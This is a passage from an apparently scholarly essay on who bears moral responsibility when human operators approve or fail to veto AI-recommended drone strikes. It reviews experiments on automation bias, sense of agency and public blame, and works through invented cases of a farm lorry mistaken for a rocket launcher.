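Operators are more likely to miss something after a long watch, but this alone does not excuse an operator who does. Suppose 15 in 100 operators would overlook the lorry when fresh, and 25 in 100 after two hours. The other 75 tired operators would still have vetoed the attack. Some of the 25 may have been playing a game on their phones, and the general effect of long watches does not excuse them. Others may have watched as carefully as anyone could and been unlucky.

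The inquiry would first have to establish whether an operator taking reasonable care would have vetoed the attack. Reasonable care means what a conscientious person with the same training would do, such as sleeping before the shift, putting the phone away and asking for relief when drowsy. It cannot mean perfect attention, which nobody maintains for hours. How often careful operators miss the lorry also affects whether a miss is evidence of carelessness. If they miss it 80 per cent of the time and careless operators 95 per cent, careless operators are only about 1.2 times as likely to miss it, so a miss is hardly evidence of carelessness. If the rates are 5 and 50 per cent, careless operators are ten times as likely to miss it. Even then, the inquiry would need to know how common carelessness was, and should look for direct signs of it.

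Even if no amount of care at the console would have been enough, the operator may still be to blame for accepting the task. An experienced operator who knows that nobody can do the job well, but volunteers for a double shift because it pays more, has accepted a task that they cannot perform and that other people's lives depend on. Blame can then be traced to that choice, as it was with the officer who asked for the twenty-second system. The operator is fully excused only if they also could neither refuse the task nor make it safer, or had no reason to suspect that it was beyond them.

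Suppose the operator in version C is the conscript from earlier, who could go to prison for refusing to serve, and is four hours into his watch. After the second hour he told his sergeant that he could no longer concentrate, and the sergeant ordered him to stay at the console. He kept his eyes on the screen, but he was still reading the warning when the missile left. He took what care he could and had asked to be relieved, so he has an excuse that the long watch alone did not give him. The sergeant might be to blame for keeping him there, unless there was nobody to replace the conscript and the sergeant had no authority to stop the drone's attacks.

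An army can test whether its operators are able to use the veto before a disaster happens. It can run their usual console with recorded targets, include a mislabelled lorry in the fourth hour, and count how many trained operators stop the attack in time. If nearly all of them do, an operator who failed to stop a real attack has more to explain. If nine in ten fail and the army keeps the arrangement anyway, its commanders know that the veto gives people on the ground very little protection.

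## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's recommendation

In versions A and B, the software proposes a target and the operator approves or rejects it, without having to watch a screen for hours and then react. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing versions of Sharkey's claim that people tend to accept whatever target a computer proposes.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, instead of checking other evidence. Following wrong advice is an error of commission. The operator in version A makes one by approving the attack on the lorry although the video shows pipes. Missing something because the machine gave no alert is an error of omission. The operator would have made one if the target had been a real launcher and they had overlooked three farm workers standing next to it because the software did not mark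 them.

By this definition, the operator in version B does not show automation bias, because there is no other evidence to check. The experiments mostly concern people who had other evidence.

### Following a computer against accurate gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an influential experiment on both errors in 1999. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the computer could be wrong and told them the gauges and map were always right.

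Each student faced 100 events. The computer gave no prompt for six of them, and students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

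Even so, the students with the computer did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the others. An army could truthfully say that such an aid reduces mistakes, but the aid would also introduce mistakes that people working alone would hardly ever make.

The students followed most of the computer's wrong instructions even though they expected it to be wrong more often than it was. On average they thought its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the real figure was 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain these results. Part of the reason may be that the joystick kept them busy. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

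In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs. Some had orders to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Others learned before they started that people tend to make these two errors, and how to avoid them. Only this last kind of training reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed. Those who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training and 3.31 after the order to verify. None of the remedies reduced the errors of omission. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so an undistracted colleague might still help. But if an army merely adds "verify before approving" to the screen in version A, the operator may make just as many errors, and an inquiry may also blame the operator for not following that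 instruction.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other signs would indicate a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, but in a questionnaire afterwards they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

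Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would reduce the bias, and found no significant effect. Pilots who reported that they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Either way, the result gives some reason to doubt that naming an approver will make that person check. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signs that had never appeared, so the operator in version A might sincerely tell an inquiry that they had seen launch tubes even if they had not.

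A person who follows wrong advice may have never looked at the other evidence, given it too little weight, or looked at it without taking it in. An operator who never opens the video has neglected the task, and is usually more blameworthy than one who studies it but fails because they see what the machine's label led them to expect. The approval is the same in each case, so an inquiry would need other evidence, such as a record of what the operator opened and for how long.

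### A robot that advised at random

Mary Cummings, who coined the term "moral buffer", examined this problem in her work on decision aids for retargeting missiles, where an operator has to choose a new target at short notice. In a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, she argued that people who receive a computer's solution tend to disregard evidence against it or stop looking for any, and that time pressure can make this worse.

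*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated the decision to kill. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight grey images for about two thirds of a second each, each with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile.

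The robot introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that it disagreed with them at random, in half of the 12 rounds.

In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, which 423 people did online, they reversed their answer in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. Participants were less willing to change an answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians, which suggests they took the task seriously.

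The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of one. When the robot disagreed with participants, they changed their answers 68 per cent of the time if it talked and gestured, and 65 per cent of the time if it was a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. The two words on the screen in version B might therefore be almost as persuasive as a human-like adviser. When the robot agreed, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its advice was no better informed when it agreed than when it disagreed. An operator's confidence when approving is therefore a poor measure of how good their evidence was.

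"Overtrust" may be too harsh a word for what these people did. Once the symbol had disappeared from the image, they had only their memory to rely on, and those who deferred to the robot had been only about 50 per cent confident in their first answer. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Someone who is unsure and believes a partner is more reliable has a reason to defer.

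They could in principle have noticed that the robot was guessing. Suppose a person is right with probability q and an adviser with probability p, and their errors are independent. They disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If the person does better than chance, an adviser who disagrees with them half the time is guessing. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time and an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree in about four rounds out of twelve, whereas the random robot disagreed in six. Hardly anyone could tell the difference over so few rounds, but an army could if it kept a record of several hundred disagreements.

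### Nine countries and a military academy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and randomly varied whether its opinion was correct.

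People switched in 23 per cent of these rounds. This is lower than in Holbrook's experiments, partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they had no reason to switch.

People's reliance on AI first rose with their experience of it, then fell. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and practical use into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. But among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background made better use of the advice. The survey dates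 from 2022, and people have had much more contact with AI tools since.

In May 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's opinion against the visible features of the aircraft. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice.

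| Experiment | Participants | Evidence besides the advice | How often they gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students with a computer aid | Gauges and a map that were always right | 65% of wrong instructions |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 people | Their memory of a symbol | 58% of random disagreements |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | 423 people, online | Their memory of a symbol | 67% of random disagreements |
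| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young civilians | Visible features of the aircraft | About 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Visible features of the aircraft | About 8% of rounds with wrong advice |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last two include rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so nobody could switch to it. But a range from 8 to 67 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever a computer proposes. The cadets' result counts against the operator in version A, who, like the cadets, is a soldier and could have looked.

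The study does not show that military training made the cadets better. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the civilians in many ways, including how much they knew about AI. The two surveys were also three years apart. The cadets volunteered to identify drawings for a small amount of course credit. The experiment did not test errors of omission. The "AI" was a script the researchers wrote, so the result concerns how people treat advice labeled as AI, not how well current systems perform.

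People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 44 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45 per cent of the civilians', far more often than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high, because they count every round in which the AI was right and the person did not switch. There are so many of these rounds that they seem to include ones where the person's first answer already agreed with the AI. People may still reject good advice, and this can also kill, for example if an operator overrules software that has correctly labelled a vehicle as civilian.

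Cadets changed their minds more readily on a question of values. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-centre simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48 per cent changed their choice. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

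The robot and the human influenced the cadets almost equally, though the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Neither recommendation gave the cadets any new facts. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. But an approver often has to judge both what a target is and how much danger to civilians is acceptable in attacking it, and these cadets' answers to the second kind of question were not very stable.

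### What makes people rely on the advice

Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. Those rounds gave people less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the shorter time may not be the cause. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and they still usually deferred to the machine. Extra time would also do little to help the operator in version B, whose screen has nothing more to examine.

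The number of options on the screen also matters. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to respond to each. An AI greyed out the responses it classed as unsafe. Some participants could choose among six, four or two responses, while others could only accept or reject a single one. This last group decided faster than the others and, as the next section discusses, felt less responsible. They rejected the single option in 22 of 700 decisions.

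The option worked in the first nine emergencies, so accepting it was usually right. In the tenth, every response led to a crash. Even if all 22 rejections happened in that round, more than two thirds of the roughly 70 people in the group did not reject the option that crashed the drone. Rejecting it would not have saved the drone, so they had little reason to do so. An operator in version B who doubts the label has more reason to reject the target, because doing so would save the farm workers.

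The nearest equivalent in these experiments to the 94 per cent in version B was a description of the adviser's reliability. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. It is sensible in ordinary life to trust a tested system more, but in the experiment the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the other. People who adjust their trust to a description depend on whoever writes it. If the 94 per cent comes from tests in a desert with no farms, it will mislead a conscientious operator as easily as a careless one.

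Explanations do not reliably help. According to Kahn and colleagues, a review by Conti and Romeo (2025) indicates that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people check the advice for themselves work best. Suppose the screen in version B added "long parallel tubes detected on vehicle bed". The operator would probably find the label more convincing, even though the description fits irrigation pipes equally well.

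One such design makes people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others on planning healthy meals, in which interventions that made people think more analytically reduced their overreliance on an AI. They suggest that a period of deliberation before the advice, or advice that appears only on request, might also help with decisions to kill. Their own participants all answered before hearing from the robot, and so did the cadets, so neither experiment shows what difference the order makes. Judging first is not enough, though, since Holbrook's participants abandoned most of the judgements that the robot disputed. It probably helps most when people can go back to the evidence for their judgement, as the cadets could in the easier rounds.

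The first judgement may not be fully independent either. In the three experiments of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An operator who has read the software's labels for months may mistake something in the video for a launcher, as the software would, before any label appears. Even so, the army could easily change version A to show the video first and the label only after the operator has recorded what they see.

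### What approval changes over a hundred targets

In this invented example, software flags 100 vehicles as rocket launchers, but 10 of them are not. An approver checks each one and rejects 3 of the 10 wrong targets and, on average, 4.5 of the 90 right ones. Of the 92.5 targets approved, 7 are wrong (7.6 per cent). The table compares this approver with one who accepts everything and one who rejects the same number of targets at random.

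| | Checks each target | Accepts everything | Rejects 7.5 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 7 | 10 | 9.25 |
| Right targets approved | 85.5 | 90 | 83.25 |
| All targets approved | 92.5 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 7.6% | 10% | 10% |

The checks help somewhat, preventing three in ten mistaken attacks. Rejecting attacks at random would prevent fewer than one in ten, and the share of approved attacks that are mistaken would stay the same. But humans still approve seven in ten mistaken attacks.

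The total of three does not show that the approver had 30 per cent control over each death, because it could come about in two ways. Perhaps three of the ten vehicles were visibly farm lorries, and the other seven looked exactly like launchers on the screen. The approver then had full control over the first three attacks and no way to identify the other seven as mistakes. Or perhaps all ten were equally hard to recognise, and the approver had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each one, depending on where they happened to look. They could then have prevented any of the ten attacks, though not reliably. An inquiry into the deaths at the farm would have to find out which kind of case the lorry was, and could not do so from the approver's overall record.

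Approvers can know the overall risk much better than they can control any one death. An approver who knows these figures knows that each approval has a 7.6 per cent chance of being a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 55 per cent after ten approvals and 91 per cent after thirty. So, as with the 94 per cent score, the approver cannot claim to have been unaware of the risk, provided that the army has measured the approver's results with test images and shared them with the approver.

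An approver who accepts everything is at fault for not checking, and in every hundred nominations lets through three more mistaken attacks than a careful approver, who misses seven. But as with the operator who never asked about the software's errors, that fault led to the deaths at the farm only if a careful approver would have caught the mistake about the lorry.

The approver's share of the mistakes also depends on what the army shows on the screen. Suppose that with the video from version A the same person would reject nine of the ten wrong targets and, as before, 4.5 of the right ones. One of the 86.5 approvals would then be a mistake, or 1.2 per cent. Without the video, six more mistaken attacks would go ahead because somebody chose the cheaper screen, even though the approver authorized each one.

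## Experiments and surveys on felt responsibility and blame

After the attack on the lorry, the operator may lie awake thinking about the three deaths, or may feel that the software made the decision. The families and the newspapers may blame the operator, the army or the company that wrote the software. These reactions don't settle whether the operator is morally responsible, because people can feel guilty or be blamed without being at fault. Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any spectator, and people would think less of him if he didn't, but he is not to blame. An operator in version A who never opened the video is to blame, even if they feel no guilt afterwards.

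Psychologists can measure how responsible people feel and whom they blame, but not who is morally responsible. Their results still matter, because if people feel less responsible when they approve a machine's choice, they may take less care over it. And if the public blames whoever was closest to the machine, appointing an approver may protect everyone else from blame.

### Whether a screen can be a moral buffer

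Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a moral buffer as psychological distance that an interface creates between users and their actions, letting them feel that the machine made the decision. She distinguishes it from Albert Bandura's "moral disengagement", the mental process by which people switch off their own moral standards. The buffer is the screen or automated recommendation that makes this process easier.

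Cummings draws much of her support from research on distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks. She reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 per cent when the person was out of sight. The military psychologist Dave Grossman claimed that soldiers sometimes refuse to kill at close quarters and almost never refuse to fire from far away.

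This evidence concerns distance from the victim, which artillery crews had long before software existed. It doesn't show that people feel less responsible when they accept a recommendation on a screen. Cummings argues for that by analogy with "social loafing", the tendency of people to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group. She suggests that the computer may become another member of the group, but says that this needs much more research. Her paper argues that a moral buffer is possible but doesn't test for one.

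One part of the idea can also be present without the other. The operator in version A is far from the farm but sees it on live video. Engineers have proposed showing drone operators abstract images to spare them stress, which they would have had little reason to do if distance alone removed the feeling. The operator in version B has no picture and no part in choosing the target. DKI APCSS similarly warns of "moral insulation" and includes confidence scores among the layers that can separate decision-makers from what they decide.

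### How psychologists measure the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Asking people how far they felt that they caused something is the obvious way to measure it, but their answers can be biased. People like to take credit for successes, and *Obedience induces agentic shifts* points out that someone who has harmed another person may report little agency to escape blame. An operator facing an inquiry would have the same motive.

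Many researchers therefore also measure the sense of agency indirectly. When people press a key and a sound follows, they tend to perceive the interval between the two as shorter if they pressed the key voluntarily than if something made their finger move. Psychologists call this "intentional binding" and interpret a longer perceived interval as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, a new heading had to be chosen, set and engaged, with each step done by the participant or the automation.

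| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Software | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | Software | Software | Participant |
| Full automation | Software | Software | Software |

A message then reported whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants estimated how long after the engagement this message appeared, on a scale from zero to three seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step towards full automation, their estimates became longer and their ratings lower.

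The third level closely resembles the job of the operator in version B, who only presses a button for a decision that software has made. Participants at this level pressed the same button and triggered the same message as those with full control, but they perceived a longer gap between the press and the message. Feeling like the author of an action apparently depends partly on having chosen it.

The interval measure is disputed because something other than agency might produce the effect. Marc Buehner (2012) found that the perceived interval shortened similarly when a machine triggered the second event, which suggests that people perceive causes and effects as closer together in time whether or not anyone acted. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in people who kept still while a virtual hand pressed a button. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a 2019 review,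 interprets the flight experiment as showing that automation weakens people's perception of what causes what.

The flight experiment also had problems. Automation made a difference only when the real delay was 1.5 seconds or more, not when it was 750 milliseconds. Under full automation, participants pressed no key, so they timed the interval from a light and a sound. The two measures were strongly correlated, averaging −0.84, but each participant's correlation was based on only four points. With so few points, any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly.

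The ratings are easier to interpret. They show that people, reasonably, feel they contribute less when they do contribute less. The operator in version B who feels they played a minor part in choosing the target is right, but they still decided whether to let the missile go.

### Acting under orders

Approvers usually act under orders as well as on a machine's advice. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) had one volunteer give another painful electric shocks for money. Sometimes the volunteer chose freely whether to give the shock, and sometimes an experimenter ordered them to give it or not to. Each key press also produced a tone. When volunteers were following orders, they perceived a longer interval between the key press and the tone, and their brains responded less to the tone.

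In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim to test whether the sense of agency people lose when following orders passes to the person giving them. Agents' sense of agency fell when they received orders, but commanders' also fell when they gave them. If the same thing happens in armies, the officer who imposes the twenty-second limit and the conscript at the console could each feel that the other was mainly responsible for the deaths.

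Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, repeated the experiment with soldiers. Civilian students' estimates averaged 0.17 standard deviations below each person's own mean when they chose freely and 0.11 above it when they obeyed. Junior officer cadets showed no reliable difference between the two conditions. In a second study, senior cadets showed roughly the civilian pattern, while junior cadets and privates showed no reliable difference.

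Caspar and her co-authors conclude that life in a strict hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when people may choose freely, and that officer training may restore it. This is hard to establish from their scores, which compare each person with that person's own average, so a group that felt a strong sense of agency throughout would look much like a group that felt little. The results show more clearly that privates and junior cadets distinguished less between choosing and obeying. The study also compared different people at different career stages, so it did not track whether training changed anyone. Selection does not obviously explain the differences, because the junior cadets who later left the army had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

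A conscript who pressed "approve" under orders might therefore be sincere in saying that it did not feel like his own decision. But the volunteers in these experiments knew what the key did and could have refused to press it. When the first study appeared, Discover's *Milgram Revisited* quoted Patrick Haggard, who co-wrote the study, as saying that science can sometimes clarify how minds work but that society must choose its rules through its law. He added that those rules need to match what people are capable of.

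### AI advice in simulated strikes

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an approver's situation. In the study, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack groups of enemies. In some trials the answer was clear, because there was no risk to civilians or there were no enemies. In the difficult trials, attacking would kill enemies but endanger civilians or buildings, and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, either alone or with an AI's recommendation. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 to 100.

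| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 75.2 |
| With AI advice | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |
| Difficult trials, 15 seconds | 73.8 |
| Difficult trials, 4 seconds | 70.3 |

AI advice lowered the ratings by about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and the shorter time lowered them by about 2.5. Both changes were small, and participants still felt highly responsible in every condition. The results support a mild version of Cummings's idea, in which software somewhat reduces an operator's sense of responsibility but leaves most of it in place. Participants attacked in about 60 per cent of the difficult trials, and the researchers report no effect of AI advice or time pressure on how often they attacked.

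Nobody died in the simulation, and soldiers know they are expected to say yes when a military academy asks whether they feel responsible. This may have kept all the ratings high, but it would less easily explain the difference between conditions, since each participant experienced all of them.

### The "Don't blame me" experiment

Faas and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2026 delivery-drone experiment in which an AI left participants with six, four, two or only one possible action. Participants watched forty-second videos of drone flights that showed readings such as battery level and wind. After thirty seconds, a sound signalled an emergency. When the video stopped, the available actions appeared, such as landing or flying higher.

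*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same participants, explains how the researchers chose the remaining options. The correct action was always among them until the final emergency. In the groups with four and two options, the others were the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in a previous study. This may be why participants with two options did no better than those with six. Only the group with a single option, which had little chance to choose wrongly, made better decisions.

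The crash in the tenth emergency was unavoidable, so every participant experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from one to seven. "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" measured their own moral responsibility, and two similar statements concerned the system and its developer. Participants also rated whether they had caused the crash, could have prevented it, could have foreseen it, and understood why it happened.

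Participants with a single option felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so the effect depended on whether people had any choice between actions.

Participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible, and all the groups rated the developer about the same. An army therefore can't assume that operators who feel less responsible will regard the engineers as more responsible. The paper is inconsistent about how participants rated the system's responsibility. Its abstract states that these ratings did not change, but its results include a significant difference between the group given one option and the group given six.

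Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing the overseer's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. They warn against "pseudo-choices", options that make no difference, and think their results support this warning because people felt responsible only when their choice was meaningful. But in the final emergency, where no choice was meaningful, people with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one, even though they had no more control over the crash. This is troubling because it suggests that an army could make its operators feel more responsible by adding options that have no effect.

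The participants' earlier experience may explain part of the difference. Those with one option had succeeded in nearly every previous round, so the last crash would have looked like the AI's failure. Many of the others had already crashed drones by choosing badly, and could reasonably have assumed they had done so again. Some may have been thinking of those earlier crashes when they rated their responsibility for "the crash". An experiment in which every group had the same record before the unavoidable crash would help separate these explanations.

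The researchers acknowledge that nothing real was at stake, that the participants had little experience with drones or oversight, and that the questionnaire left out other parties, such as the company using the drone. "Responsible" is also ambiguous. Participants who agreed with the statement could have meant that they pressed the button, that watching the drone was their job, or that they deserved blame. The researchers also asked separately about blame and punishment, but the paper gives no results for those questions.

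If operators in version B, who also see only one proposal, felt as little responsibility as the single-option group, they would be underestimating what their "reject" button could do.

### How others divide the blame

Most experiments on blame for human and machine mistakes concern cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. Both also make mistakes in Versions A and C, where the software misidentified the lorry and the operator failed to stop the attack. If people judge weapons as they judge cars, an inattentive operator would face more public anger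 than an attentive engineer, even though the software's mistake came first.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people make allowances for a driver who could hardly have intervened. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer. This driver is much like the operator in version C, who has hours of nothing to do and then a few seconds to act. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

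Military cases do not all follow this pattern. Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, told participants about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. Calling it off would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to decide, and among participants who were willing to judge machines morally, more than 80 per cent thought each of them should launch. But participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and this difference was smaller for the machines. Malle and his co-authors think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that justified the launch.

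This result is worrying because an approver who expects more blame for rejecting an approved target than for attacking it has a reason to press "approve" that is unrelated to the evidence on the screen. The public could blame the operator more for attacking if the target turned out to be a farm lorry, but the operator has to decide before anyone knows that.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. They report that participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, partly excused the humans who had used it, and wanted someone to be punished. John Danaher had predicted a "retribution gap" of this kind, in which people want to punish somebody although nobody deserves it.

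So people blamed drivers who could do little, but partly excused humans who had sent out an autonomous weapon, possibly because the driver was in the car when it crashed, while nobody supervised Sparrow's weapon. If so, appointing an approver, who is present as the driver was, could shift blame from the weapon to the approver, whatever the approver could see or do. But the two kinds of study also differ in the harm, the setting and the questions. A better test would be to describe the same strike twice, once with an approver and once without.

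Research on blame for machines has not yet produced consistent results overall, according to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. Small changes to a scenario can considerably affect people's judgments. The experiments in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* found that people attributed less moral agency to an AI than to a human driver when the decision followed utilitarian reasoning, but found no significant difference when it followed a moral rule.

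*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the uses became more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. The survey did not measure blame. Its questions described a human in the loop without the details that separate version A from version B, so a government could gain much of the same public approval with either.

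### Whether feeling less responsible makes people less careful

Some experiments outside the military suggest that people behave worse when they can share a decision with a machine. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less. Generally generous people were more inclined to involve the AI, so those who did were probably not just the more selfish participants. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

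Scientific American reports on a study in *Nature* in which thousands of participants cheated more when they delegated a task to an AI, especially when they could instruct it without explicitly asking for anything dishonest. These participants are perhaps more like a commander than an approver, since a commander can ask for more launchers destroyed per hour without ordering anyone to be careless about farm lorries.

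These participants gained money by behaving badly, while an approver gains at most a little time or a superior's goodwill. The evidence on oversight itself is more mixed. In *Give Me a Choice*, participants who had only one option found the task less meaningful, and increasingly so as it went on. Among those with several options, the people who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, though doing well may have made them feel autonomous. But the single-option group still saved the most drones. Lost motivation would do the most harm when the AI is wrong and the overseer can intervene, a situation that group never faced.

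Making people answer for their decisions may help. Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation made fewer errors of both kinds. But the professional pilots in the previous section did not improve significantly when researchers made them accountable, so this remedy is less dependable than the experiment suggests.

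Even if an interface makes operators less careful, it does not excuse them. An operator in version A who feels that "the system decided" still has several minutes, a video and a "reject" button. If a weak feeling of responsibility removed responsibility, people could free themselves from blame by becoming callous, and an army could excuse its operators by designing an interface that weakened the feeling. A drop of 6 points out of 200 is far from a total loss of that feeling. A loss would matter more if it were so complete that the operator could no longer recognise a reason to stop, because that would undermine the guidance control that Fischer and Ravizza require.

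The people who choose the interface bear more blame if they know how it affects operators' decisions. Suppose tests showed that operators who saw one proposed target rejected far fewer farm vehicles than operators who had to choose among several objects in the video. An army that kept the single proposal because it was faster would share the blame for the extra deaths, including those that a more careful operator could have prevented.

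### Whether ordinary judgements are evidence

One could object that the public's judgements deserve more weight. "Responsible" is an ordinary word, and philosophers test their own theories by asking what people would say about cases, as Frankfurt did with Jones and Black. If most people blame a driver who could hardly have avoided a crash, perhaps blame requires less control than philosophers think. Some philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, understand responsibility in terms of attitudes such as resentment, so for them it would be odd to study responsibility without asking what people actually resent.

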